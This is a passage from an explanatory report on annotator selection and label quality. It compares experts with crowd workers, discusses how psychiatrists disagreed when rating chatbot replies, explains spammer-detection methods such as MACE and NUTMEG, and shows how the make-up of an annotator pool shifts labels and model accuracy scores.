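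Yang and colleagues suggest that their result differs because their experts had advanced medical training and their task was harder. The kind of difficulty probably matters too. Dumitrache's team had already highlighted the terms, so workers only had to decide how the sentence related them, while Yang's workers had to find the relevant words themselves and missed many. The model trained on the workers' labels for the 1,000 random abstracts found 49% of the relevant text, compared with 63% for the model trained on expert labels, although a larger share of the text it marked was relevant. In a related task, annotators highlighted descriptions of a trial's participants. One sentence began "Primary RP were screened", and a reader who doesn't know that RP stands for Raynaud's phenomenon, a circulation disorder, may not realise that these are the patients. Combining workers' labels by majority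 vote doesn't recover a passage that most of them missed.

The two studies also used different tests. Yang and colleagues scored every model against labels from medical experts, which may have favoured models trained on other experts' labels. Dumitrache and colleagues settled disputed labels themselves, although they had devised the crowdsourcing method they were testing.

Crowd labels were still useful in Yang's study. F1 rose to 0.70 when experts labelled the 1,000 most difficult abstracts and crowd workers labelled the rest, compared with 0.68 when experts labelled 1,000 abstracts chosen at random.

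### What "expert-level" can mean

B-lines are bright streaks in a lung ultrasound that indicate congestion, for instance from heart failure. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023), Duggan, Jin and colleagues asked six experts and the users of a phone app to sort short clips into those with no B-lines, separate B-lines or merged ones. The experts' majority vote served as the correct answer for 198 test clips. For each, the researchers combined about 41 opinions from the app's more accurate users, although seven would have been nearly as accurate.

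The crowd matched the experts' majority on 87.9% of the clips, and the average expert matched it on 85.0%. Each expert's own label counted towards that majority, so the researchers also compared each expert with the majority of the other five. On this fairer test, the average expert matched the majority on 80.8% of the clips and the crowd on 87.4%.

The experts agreed unanimously on only about half of the clips. A majority vote of 41 people varies less than one person's opinion, so it tends to be closer to another majority vote. Being closer doesn't show that the crowd detected congestion better, because the correct answers came only from experts looking at the same clips.

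The crowd's advantage came from clips of healthy-looking lungs, without B-lines, which made up 70% of the test. The crowd matched the experts' majority on 99.3% of these clips, while the average expert matched it on 91.5%. On clips with separate B-lines, the crowd was right 50% of the time and the average expert 64%, though this difference was not statistically significant. A hospital looking for early signs of congestion would care more about accuracy on these clips than about the overall score.

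Of the users whose opinions counted, 53% reported medical experience, so this was not a crowd of lay people. The app also showed users the experts' answer after each training clip, so they were learning to judge as these experts did. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, which makes the app, one of them as chief executive, and a third is a former employee who holds shares in the company. The study is better evidence for testing and training annotators than for replacing experts with untrained people.

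Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than lay people do. Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, had two groups check the same ten medical claims from Twitter against published research. Agreement was about equally low among nine computational linguistics students (a kappa of 0.24) and ten people with a biomedical background (0.22). The groups' majority verdicts matched on eight claims. On the other two, the experts found supporting evidence and the students didn't. Ten claims are too few for firm conclusions, but low agreement doesn't prove that annotators lack expertise.

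### Experience of a community as expertise

Two of the five annotators in the example about drivers from the valley recognised the insult because they knew who lived there. Such knowledge, or experience of campaigning against racism and sexism, may matter more than a degree for detecting abuse.

In 2016, Waseem compared amateur annotators with feminist and anti-racist activists. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, report that the amateurs were more likely to label a text as hate speech, and that models trained on the activists' labels performed better. Perhaps the activists' experience helped them separate hate speech from text that merely contained crude or offensive words.

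Zhang and colleagues describe the amateurs' extra labels as wrong, but this assumes that the activists' definition of hate speech is right. The models' better performance doesn't prove that it is, because consistent labels are easier for a model to learn whether or not they are correct.

Patton and colleagues compared how graduate students and community experts labelled tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. They concluded, according to Zhang and colleagues, that labelling posts from vulnerable populations requires domain expertise.

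Suppose a teenager posts a line about a gun and a street corner. A student from elsewhere may label it as a threat, while an annotator from the neighbourhood may recognise a lyric that people there quote in memory of a friend who died on that corner. The local annotator knows a fact that the student doesn't, and anyone could confirm it by finding the song. A doctor who recognises an abbreviation in a trial report has the same kind of advantage. No exam certifies local knowledge, however, so a developer has to test for it another way, such as by asking applicants what certain phrases mean. Such a test is worthwhile because crowd workers often misrepresent their backgrounds to qualify for more tasks, as Zhang and colleagues note.

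Experience affects what people find hurtful or frightening, as well as which facts they know. Zhang and colleagues distinguish disagreements that shrink when annotators get more information from those that remain. A developer could therefore tell the student where the lyric comes from and ask for a new label. If the student changes the label, the local annotator knew something the student didn't. If the student still finds the post threatening, the two annotators are applying different standards.

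One well-informed local may be enough to explain a lyric, but can't represent the neighbourhood's views on what counts as a threat. Local knowledge is also narrow, so someone who knows one part of Chicago may misread posts from another city or slang from a younger generation.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Experts in the same profession can apply different standards. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages from people in distress. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and discussing practice examples, then separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

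Jafari and colleagues measured the reliability of the scores with the intraclass correlation:

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 |
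| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Under the guidelines the researchers used, agreement below 0.40 is poor. Psychiatrists often disagree about real patients too. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of a diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. A rater who sees only a short text exchange has even less information.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about dangerous situations. Their scores deviated from their shared average by 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, by 0.57 for self-harm and by 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues name suicide and self-harm as the categories with the most disagreement, but in their table the deviation is marginally larger for replies that might reinforce hallucinations than for suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small for a five-point scale.

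Interviews after the ratings revealed three different outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and asked about every reply, "could this hurt someone?" A harmless reply could score well even if it helped little. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another, and that a chatbot can't determine how isolated a user is or whom the user could turn to for help.

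These outlooks explain the worst result in the table. C gave a high score for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI, not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave 163 a 2.

For this factor, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which is worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low, but a constant gap between raters is enough to produce a negative alpha. If A gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither ranked any reply above another. C's actual scores for boundaries hardly varied, so averaging them with A's mainly lowers every reply's score by a similar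 amount.

It is less certain that C's scores on all eight factors reflect a single outlook. Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores for severity and likelihood of harm to mean that C saw more danger in the replies. But they also describe 5 as the best score on every factor, and on that scale high scores would mean that C saw less danger than the others.

Some of the disagreement about boundaries might disappear if the instructions stated whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI, because A could apply such a rule without agreeing with it. The developer would still have to choose the rule, and these psychiatrists would give conflicting advice.

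Three psychiatrists can't represent their whole profession, and all three trained in the United States. Each represented one outlook, so the study can't separate the effect of a school of psychiatry from the habits of one psychiatrist. It also can't show how consistent each psychiatrist was, because nobody rated the same reply twice. Having 8,640 ratings doesn't solve these problems, just as 50 ratings from one strict annotator don't show that a whole group is strict. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof and want other panels to repeat the study.

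### What larger panels can and can't fix

Ten German physicians agreed much better on a more factual task. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), they judged whether AI models' answers to medical exam questions were correct. On the 200 questions that all ten rated, the average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.61. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the psychiatrists' results, which are intraclass correlations. The physicians also had an easier job, because the reference answer was on the screen.

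The same physicians also rated how difficult each question was, but their agreement was poor (alpha = 0.21). Agreement therefore depends on what annotators are asked to judge as well as on who they are. Doctors cannot check a question's difficulty against a reference, as they can with an answer.

The physicians could also abstain if they lacked the specialist knowledge to judge an answer, and they did so more often on questions they found difficult. This option is useful for any expert panel because a neurologist who has to guess about a skin disease isn't giving an expert judgment.

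The average rating from a larger panel can be reliable even when individual experts agree poorly. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts rated 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. On four of five measures, including empathy and overall quality, the intraclass correlation was 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert's ratings but 0.79 to 0.84 for the panel average.

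The panel figures are somewhat too high. They match what the standard formula gives for the average of 15 experts, but each session received only eight to ten ratings. With nine experts, the formula gives 0.69 to 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues therefore present the averages as descriptive only.

If Jafari's three psychiatrists are typical, the average rating from a panel of 15 would have a reliability of about 0.85 on all the factors combined, up from 0.27 for one psychiatrist. The panel's average would therefore be a precise estimate of psychiatrists' average opinion, even though individuals agree little with one another. Jafari and colleagues object that an average of conflicting outlooks may match no psychiatrist's judgement, and a larger panel wouldn't solve that problem. The average also depends on who is on the panel, and one with more people like C would produce a different but also steady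 average.

The fifth counselling measure, how well the counsellor responded when clients argued against changing, was unreliable even when averaged across the panel (0.30, compared with 0.03 for one expert). The simulated clients rarely resisted, so the experts had little to judge. Conversations with more resistance might have improved reliability more than extra experts would.

Panels often include several professions but can't be used to compare them. The lung ultrasound panel had four emergency physicians, a radiologist and a sonographer (a technician who performs scans), and each of the six matched the majority on between 77% and 91% of the clips. With only one radiologist and one sonographer, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the profession or the person. Comparing professions or specialties requires several members of each to label the same items.

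### Adjudication

In adjudication, experts discuss the items they disagree on until they settle on one label, though sometimes a senior colleague or the research team decides instead. Adding a vote, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to explain or defend a judgement. When the first two German physicians disagreed about an answer, a tenth rated it independently.

Discussion improves most on a majority vote when experts overlook things. Suppose three radiologists each independently have an even chance of spotting a faint nodule on a scan. A majority vote will find it half of the time, but there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of them sees it and can point it out to the others. Discussion can therefore recover much of what a vote would miss, provided the others recognise the nodule once they see it. It can also correct slips such as the one about the Egyptian president's job, which anyone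 could settle by rereading the sentence.

When experts settle on a label through discussion, the label doesn't show how they reached agreement. They may all have seen a nodule once someone pointed it out, or two junior doctors may have deferred to a senior one. In either case, the dataset contains one label that appears certain. Three matching labels after a discussion are also weaker evidence than three that matched beforehand, because the experts have influenced each other.

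Adjudicators may also remove the most informative items. Dumitrache's team examined every sentence on which the crowd and the medical student disagreed, and dropped 47 that it couldn't decide. The researchers regretted this because they had designed their method to handle ambiguous sentences. A test without such sentences measures only how well a model handles clear cases, though real medical text also contains unclear ones.

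Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists. The 90 minutes of joint preparation hadn't produced agreement, and the researchers feared that longer discussion would produce conformity. They also argue that the psychiatrists understood the scales and held different values, and that there was no correct answer for a discussion to uncover.

The argument from preparation is weak on its own, because a short session on the scales is not the same as discussing each disputed reply. But Kiuchi and colleagues mention earlier studies in which raters of counselling sessions trained for about 40 hours and still reached only fair agreement on some measures. The argument about values is stronger for boundaries than for correctness. If one psychiatrist had missed a false statement about a drug, a colleague could have pointed it out without either having to give up a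 clinical philosophy.

Developers can keep most of the benefit of adjudication and lose less information by recording each expert's label before the experts discuss the item. They can then store the original labels with the final one and the reason for any change, and let the experts leave an item unresolved.

### Whom to ask

A developer can learn what kind of panel a task needs by having several experts label a few dozen items separately and then explain any labels they disagree on. If they rarely disagree, and quickly accept a correction when they do, one expert per item is enough, with a second checking a sample. If the task turns out to need no special knowledge, several lay annotators can replace the expert.

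Experts may overlook things, such as faint signs on a scan, that they accept once a colleague points them out. Each such item needs labels from several experts, followed by adjudication of any disagreements.

If experts understand each other's reasons and still disagree, the developer should recruit several people from each major school of thought, since one person can't represent a whole school. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start rating, and keeping the ratings from different outlooks separate. The developer must then choose which standard the system will follow. The right standard for a crisis line may be wrong for a general chatbot, whose users may be in danger or merely curious.

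A mixed panel is best when the profession lacks some of the necessary knowledge, or when other people also have a claim to set the standard. Its members can answer different questions. Psychiatrists can judge whether a reply gives dangerous advice about medication, while people who have been patients can judge whether its tone would make them stop asking for help. Local annotators could explain what a phrase in the Chicago posts means before specialists in preventing violence decide whether anyone is at risk.

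## How can careless work be told apart from a different view?

Careless annotators and careful annotators who hold a minority view both often disagree with the majority, so a developer can't tell them apart by agreement alone. The developer needs other evidence, such as whether an annotator gives the same answer when asked again and can explain it.

Suppose seven people label the same 100 forum comments. Four of them agree on every comment, marking 20 as toxic and 80 as not toxic. The other three behave differently:

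- Vera comes from the valley and reads every comment. She agrees about the 20 toxic ones, but she also recognises insults to her neighbours in 30 of the other 80.
- Rob skips three comments in every eight and clicks "toxic" on those. When he does read a comment, he agrees with the four.
- Finn reads nothing and always clicks "not toxic".

Finn matches the four on 80 comments. Vera matches them on 70, and so does Rob on average. A developer who dismissed the people with the lowest agreement would lose Vera before Finn, and the agreement score wouldn't reveal the mistake. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, point out that removing the annotators who agree least always raises agreement, however good their work was, until only one annotator is left.

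### Estimating skill without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. The method works like this:

1. Start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the guess, and record how often that person gives each answer for each true category.
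3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for each item, so that reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and toxic and non-toxic comments are equally common. The reliable annotator calls a comment toxic and the other two disagree. The reliable annotator's label gives odds of 19 to 1 that the comment is toxic, and each of the other labels divides those odds by 1.5. The result is 8.4 to 1, or an 89% probability that the comment is toxic, although a majority vote would label it "not toxic".

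Recording errors separately for each category also helps to distinguish annotators who favour one label from those who guess. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, applied the method to five dentists who had looked for tooth decay on X-rays. In 789 cases, only the fifth dentist saw decay. They estimated that the first four dentists were very accurate on healthy teeth but missed more of the decay, and that the fifth was much better at spotting decay than at recognising healthy teeth. The fifth dentist's labels are still useful, because a "healthy" label from someone who rarely misses decay is strong evidence that the tooth is healthy.

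However, the method compares everyone with a single set of true labels, which it infers from the same data. When Pullin and colleagues reanalysed Dawid and Skene's original data, in which anaesthetists rated 45 patients, they found almost no doubt about 40 of the patients. That confidence is justified only if the anaesthetists made their errors independently. In the forum example, where four annotators all miss the insults, the method would leave just as little doubt that Vera is wrong.

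### MACE and the careful dissenter

Hovy and colleagues designed MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) specifically to find spammers. It assumes that labels arise in four steps:

1. Each item has one true label.
2. For each item, an annotator either tries or "spams". The probability of trying is that annotator's competence.
3. An annotator who tries always gives the true label.
4. An annotator who spams picks a label out of personal habit, such as always choosing the first option, without regard to the item.

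An algorithm then looks for the true labels, competences and habits that make the observed labels most probable. Because the four unanimous annotators determine the inferred truth in the forum example, the best-fitting competence is easy to calculate for the other three. It is the share of the 20 "toxic" comments that a person marked toxic, minus the share of the other 80 that the person marked toxic:

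| | Marked toxic, of the 20 | Marked toxic, of the 80 | Agreement with the four | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 20 | 30 | 70% | 0.625 |
| Rob (on average) | 20 | 30 | 70% | 0.625 |
| Finn | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 |

MACE detects Finn's careless work, even though Finn had the highest raw agreement of the three. But it gives Vera and Rob the same score. The model fits Vera's labels best by assuming that she clicked "toxic" on three comments in eight without reading them, which is what Rob did. Adding assumptions about typical annotators, as Hovy and colleagues recommend, would change the scores, but Vera's and Rob's would still be equal.

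The assumption that people are always right when they try is reasonable for some tasks. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three of Snow and colleagues' language tasks. Its competence scores correlated with the workers' actual accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, while the correlation for average kappa ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. The assumption causes problems when developers apply it to matters of opinion.

Some recent methods still mistake a different view for careless work. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's expertise while training a language model, and treats the rest of that person's labels as random guesses. On three datasets, this beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points of accuracy. Two of the datasets contain judgements of personal attacks and toxicity on Wikipedia. A worker with a different idea of what counts as an attack would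 look inexpert, and the model would learn less from that worker's labels.

### One true label for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes one of MACE's assumptions by giving each item a separate true label for each group of annotators. Annotators who are trying give their own group's true label, while spammers follow a personal habit, as in MACE. If the valley's residents form a group and most of them recognise the same 30 insults, Vera's labels no longer count as mistakes, but Rob's still do because nobody else shares his pattern.

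The researchers tested this on simulated data, where they knew who was spamming. They created 150 annotators, put 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and gave each a personal spamming rate. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and received five annotations. Across the simulations, the share of items on which the groups truly differed ranged from 0 to 100%, and the average spamming rate from 0 to 25%. NUTMEG's competence scores correlated with the true ones at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

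The advantage would probably be smaller on real data, because the average includes simulations in which the two groups disagreed about most or all items, much more than real groups usually do. When true disagreement was very rare, NUTMEG overestimated it and must therefore have counted some spam as a minority view.

The simulated annotators also fit NUTMEG's assumptions, because everyone in a group holds the same view. In real data, most disagreement is within groups. If one of Vera's neighbours reads every comment carefully but isn't bothered by the insults, NUTMEG will give that neighbour a low score, just as MACE gave one to Vera.

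Careless work is also harder to tell apart from a different view when the group holding that view is small. With five labels per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of items receive no label from the minority and another 41% receive only one. If Vera is the only annotator from the valley, the model has nobody from there to compare her with, and random clicking would explain her labels just as well. In a second simulation, NUTMEG needed five labels per item to recover the views of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy, and more than 15 for a 10% minority.

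NUTMEG also requires each annotator's group as input, so a developer who hasn't thought of the valley as a group can't enter it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead infers the groups from the labels by clustering annotators who agree with each other. But spammers who all click the first option also agree with each other, so the annotators in a cluster don't necessarily share a point of view.

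On real ratings from POPQUORN, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw labels. The models didn't differ significantly on offensiveness, and Ivey and colleagues suggest that the groups didn't differ systematically on that task. This fits Maurer and colleagues' finding that the differences between groups in the same offensiveness ratings were too uncertain to be significant.

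### How filters perform on real spammers

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three filters on people whom earlier researchers had identified as spammers. One used MACE's competence scores, and another used each annotator's average kappa with the others.

The third used CrowdTruth, which multiplies two scores. One measures how closely an annotator's labels match those of other annotators, and the other how closely they match the combined labels. Both give less weight to items that divide annotators, so disagreeing about an unclear item lowers an annotator's score less. This protects dissenters only when there are enough of them. When Vera alone calls a comment toxic and six people don't, the comment looks fairly clear, and she loses most of the credit for it.

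The researchers tested the filters on two datasets. In part of DICES, 123 people each rated 350 chatbot conversations, and 19 of the raters were spammers. In a survey about working on Mechanical Turk, 207 people answered 16 questions, and 40 of them were spammers. Each filter ranked the annotators and removed those at the bottom. The researchers then counted how many people each filter classified correctly as spammers or genuine annotators.

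Keeping everyone correctly classifies 85% of the people in DICES and 81% of those in the survey. Each spammer a filter removes raises this accuracy, and each genuine annotator it removes lowers it by the same amount. The filters were most accurate when they removed only the bottom 2% to 4% of people. In DICES that is at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers remained. In the survey, no filter was more accurate than keeping everyone, so at least half of the people removed at every cut-off were genuine.

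As more people were removed, every filter eventually moved the average answers away from those of the genuine annotators. Most filters also reduced the variety of answers, and CrowdTruth did so fastest. A developer who removed the bottom 15% of workers because about 15% are spammers would mostly be removing people with unusual opinions.

The filters did badly partly because they target the wrong behaviour. Most of the real spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, as Finn does. All three filters worked well when Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers who answered at random. When the artificial spammers always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth did worse than removing nobody. MACE caught all of them in DICES but failed in the survey, where the same answer was the most common one for most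 questions, so someone who always chose it looked highly competent.

Two datasets are a narrow basis for general advice, and one of them is an opinion survey rather than a labelling task. The researchers considered 22 datasets, but most either didn't record who the spammers were or no longer included their answers. The 59 people may not all have been spammers. The original researchers identified them through several checks, including looking at their answers. If those checks were good at catching uniform spammers, who always click the same button, that type would be overrepresented among the 59.

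### Asking the same person twice

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a method from survey research. Someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours in one interview and four in the next. The habit hasn't changed, so the difference between the answers shows how much error each contains. For labels, the researchers distinguish four sources of variation:

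| Source | Example | What happens when the person labels the item again? |
|---|---|---|
| The item is hard to judge | A remark that may or may not be sarcastic | Even careful people may change their answer |
| The annotator has a stable reading of this item | Vera recognises an insult | The answer stays the same |
| The annotator has a general tendency | A strict person marks many comments as toxic | The answer stays the same |
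| Momentary noise | Tiredness or a slip of the mouse | The answer often changes |

Showing annotators the same comments twice distinguishes Vera's different view from Rob's careless work. If Vera sees the 30 disputed comments again, she will mark nearly all of them toxic. Rob will skip different comments the second time, so he will mark only about 11 of his 30 toxic again. Even ten repeated comments would usually be enough. Rob has less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer on at least eight of the ten, while someone who is 90% consistent has a 93% chance.

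Repeats don't expose Finn, who is perfectly consistent, so they need to be combined with a check for people who hardly vary their answers. They also don't show that a stable answer is right, since someone who has misunderstood the instructions may misapply them the same way both times.

Few researchers ask annotators to label the same item twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a search by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported how consistent annotators were with themselves. Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait before repeating an item. Annotators may remember their first answer if the gap is too short, or may have changed their minds if it is too long. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two chatbot replies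 were, and repeated some pairs after a substantial delay and in reverse order.

Careful annotators can also change their answers. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the role of each in the story, then did it again months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but often chose different labels. Much the same sequence of roles appeared, starting one step earlier or later. The study had only one reader, but random clicking wouldn't produce that pattern. People also learn as they work, which is why *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares annotators' labels for the same texts before and after their main task.

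The choice of items to repeat matters too. For the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either person's did with their own earlier scores. The researchers had deliberately included texts on which the two had first disagreed by more than 50 points. Some of those gaps would have come from slips, which people are unlikely to repeat, so agreement would have risen even if the two had not come to share a standard. A developer should therefore repeat some undisputed items as well, and compare each annotator's consistency with that of other people on the same items. If nearly everyone changes their answer, the item is probably unclear.

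### Asking for reasons

Annotators can also review their own reasoning. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked four annotators to judge whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label but had to justify each in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw every justification for each item, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own justification.

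In one item, annotators read that a newspaper insert might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents" and judged whether it followed that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text gives a price of 5 or 6 cents. Two others wrote that the text gives only the lowest price, and on review everyone accepted that explanation. The first annotator also rejected their own argument on review, but two of the others accepted it, so a majority vote among the reviewers wouldn't have identified it as a mistake.

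Annotators stood by 89% of their 1,933 justifications. If identical labels for the same item are counted once, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were classed as errors. Keeping only the justifications that the annotators who wrote them still accepted raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 accepted labels per item, so the dataset contained both errors and real differences in interpretation. Keeping only the justifications that most of the other annotators accepted raised alpha to 0.69, but this increase is less informative because removing views that others reject is bound to raise agreement.

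The review isn't a pure test of consistency, because annotators saw the others' arguments alongside their own. Someone who withdrew a label may have noticed a slip or been persuaded. The review is also slow, as each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or roughly 20 minutes per item for the four combined.

Chew and colleagues used VariErr to estimate the sources of variation in their framework. Annotators differed a great deal in how often they rejected their own justifications, but this rate hardly varied between items. The researchers concluded that much of the disagreement came from stable differences between people. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also found personal patterns in this dataset, with one annotator choosing "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". But how readily four people reject their own justifications isn't the same as how differently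 they interpret a text. The data also can't be used to estimate momentary noise, because nobody labelled the same item twice, and the two "trials" in Chew and colleagues' analysis are two ways of scoring the same label.

Reasons are useful even when annotators agree. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that in about 13% of a similar dataset, people gave the same label but understood the text differently. But written reasons favour people who write easily in the language of the task. VariErr's annotators were the first author and master's students in computational linguistics, so we can learn little from them about how a worker would manage in a third language. Letting people answer in their own language, or record their reasons aloud, would make the comparison fairer.

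### Attention checks and timing

An attention check is a question with an obvious answer that a developer mixes in with the real items. But the answer may be obvious only to the developer. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes 12 items intended as attention checks because all the annotators of an earlier dataset had agreed on them. The new annotators disagreed even on these. Dismissing people for "wrong" answers would have excluded some who had read the sentences differently.

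A better check doesn't depend on interpretation. In the study of similar chatbot replies, some pairs were the same reply twice, so anyone paying attention should have rated them as identical. An instruction to choose a particular answer also works if the annotator understands the language well. D3CODE's checks, by contrast, were comments that its makers considered obviously harmless, and people from 21 countries may not all agree about that.

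Careful people also fail checks by accident. If careful annotators each miss one check in 20, a developer who sets five checks and allows no failures will exclude 23% of them. Allowing one failure cuts this to 2%. But these figures assume that failures are independent. Someone who misunderstands a word that appears in every check will fail them all, like the Venezuelan image labellers whose apparent errors came from translation. There is little direct evidence of how often checks exclude people for such reasons. Developers could collect it by comparing failure rates between countries and languages before they dismiss anyone.

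Response times can reveal annotators who answer faster than anyone could read, but they are less useful for judging everyone else. Someone who knows an insult may recognise it at a glance, while someone reading in a second language may need twice as long to understand a harmless comment. A cut-off based on the average annotator could therefore penalise people who answer quickly because they know the material, and miss people who answer slowly because they are confused.

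How annotators use the time is more revealing. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of chatbot replies before choosing the better one. Those who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have switched back and forth between the two replies at least twice. The researchers interpret this switching as indecision. It also suggests that some annotators who disagree are working hard on a close decision, and a filter based on agreement would treat them as careless.

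## Does a varied pool change the model trained on its labels?

A varied pool does change the model, but the measured changes are mostly modest. Developers often lose the variety they recruited, either when they combine the labels or, with chatbots, when they show annotators replies that hardly differ. The way developers process the labels can affect the model more than their choice of annotators.

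### Recruited, then outvoted

Suppose 20% of a pool would call a certain kind of comment unsafe, and a developer sends each comment of this kind to five annotators drawn at random. A majority vote stores "unsafe" only if at least three of the five choose it:

- Exactly three do so with probability 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512.
- Exactly four do so with probability 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064.
- All five do so with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.0003.

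The total is 0.058, so the dataset labels only about 5.8% of these comments unsafe, even though a fifth of the pool objects to them.

Suppose the objectors all belong to one group, and the developer worked hard to raise that group's share of the pool from 10% to 20%. At 10%, the majority vote labelled 0.9% of the comments "unsafe", so doubling the group's share changed the labels of only 5% of the comments.

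If 50% of the pool would call the comments unsafe, the three probabilities are 10/32, 5/32 and 1/32, which add up to one half. The objectors are no longer usually outvoted, but each label now depends on which annotators happen to be chosen, so very similar comments will get opposite labels.

### Scores can change when the model doesn't

Developers also use labels to grade models, so a different pool can change a model's reported accuracy without changing the model. Ding, You and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, measured this effect. They asked more than 1,000 American crowdworkers to rate how positive or negative speakers were in 500 short YouTube clips, which came from an existing dataset. They then took three models trained on that dataset's original labels and graded them against different mixtures of the new ratings. These are the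 percentages of clips that each model correctly classified as positive or negative:

| Labels used for grading | MulT | MAG-BERT | MAG-XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 79.1 | 81.1 | 86.1 |
| New ratings, mixture closest to the original labels | 77.8 | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| New ratings, weighted to match the US population | 77.0 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| New ratings, mixture furthest from the original labels | 72.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
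| Women's ratings only | 76.8 | 74.6 | 75.4 |
| Everyone else's ratings only | 73.2 | 74.2 | 72.6 |

To find the closest and furthest mixtures, Ding and colleagues divided annotators into 16 groups by age and gender and used a computer search to find the most extreme weights. Going from one extreme to the other lowers the models' scores by 3.7 to 4.9 points. They point out that this is more than most new models in the field improve on their predecessors.

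It is also a worst case. Each clip had only about 15 ratings spread over 16 groups, so many groups gave it one rating or none. A search for the mixture that disagrees most with the original labels will tend to favour groups with noisy averages as well as groups with different views. Ordinary comparisons give smaller differences. Switching from White to non-White annotators changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

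The largest drop in the table, MAG-XLNet's loss of 9.5 points between the original labels and the new mixture most like them, has little to do with demographics. The new annotators hadn't seen the original training videos, and the model may have picked up quirks of the original labels. MAG-XLNet is clearly the best of the three models on the original labels, but it is slightly behind MulT, the oldest, on ratings weighted to the US population. A seven-point lead can therefore disappear when other people label the test, although MulT's advantage of at most eight clips is too small to show that it is the better model.

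### One toxicity model per pool

To find out whether the pool changes the model, researchers have to train models on different people's labels for the same items. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* with 25,500 comments from news sites. They recruited three pools of Americans (African American, LGBTQ and a general control group) and collected five ratings per comment from each.

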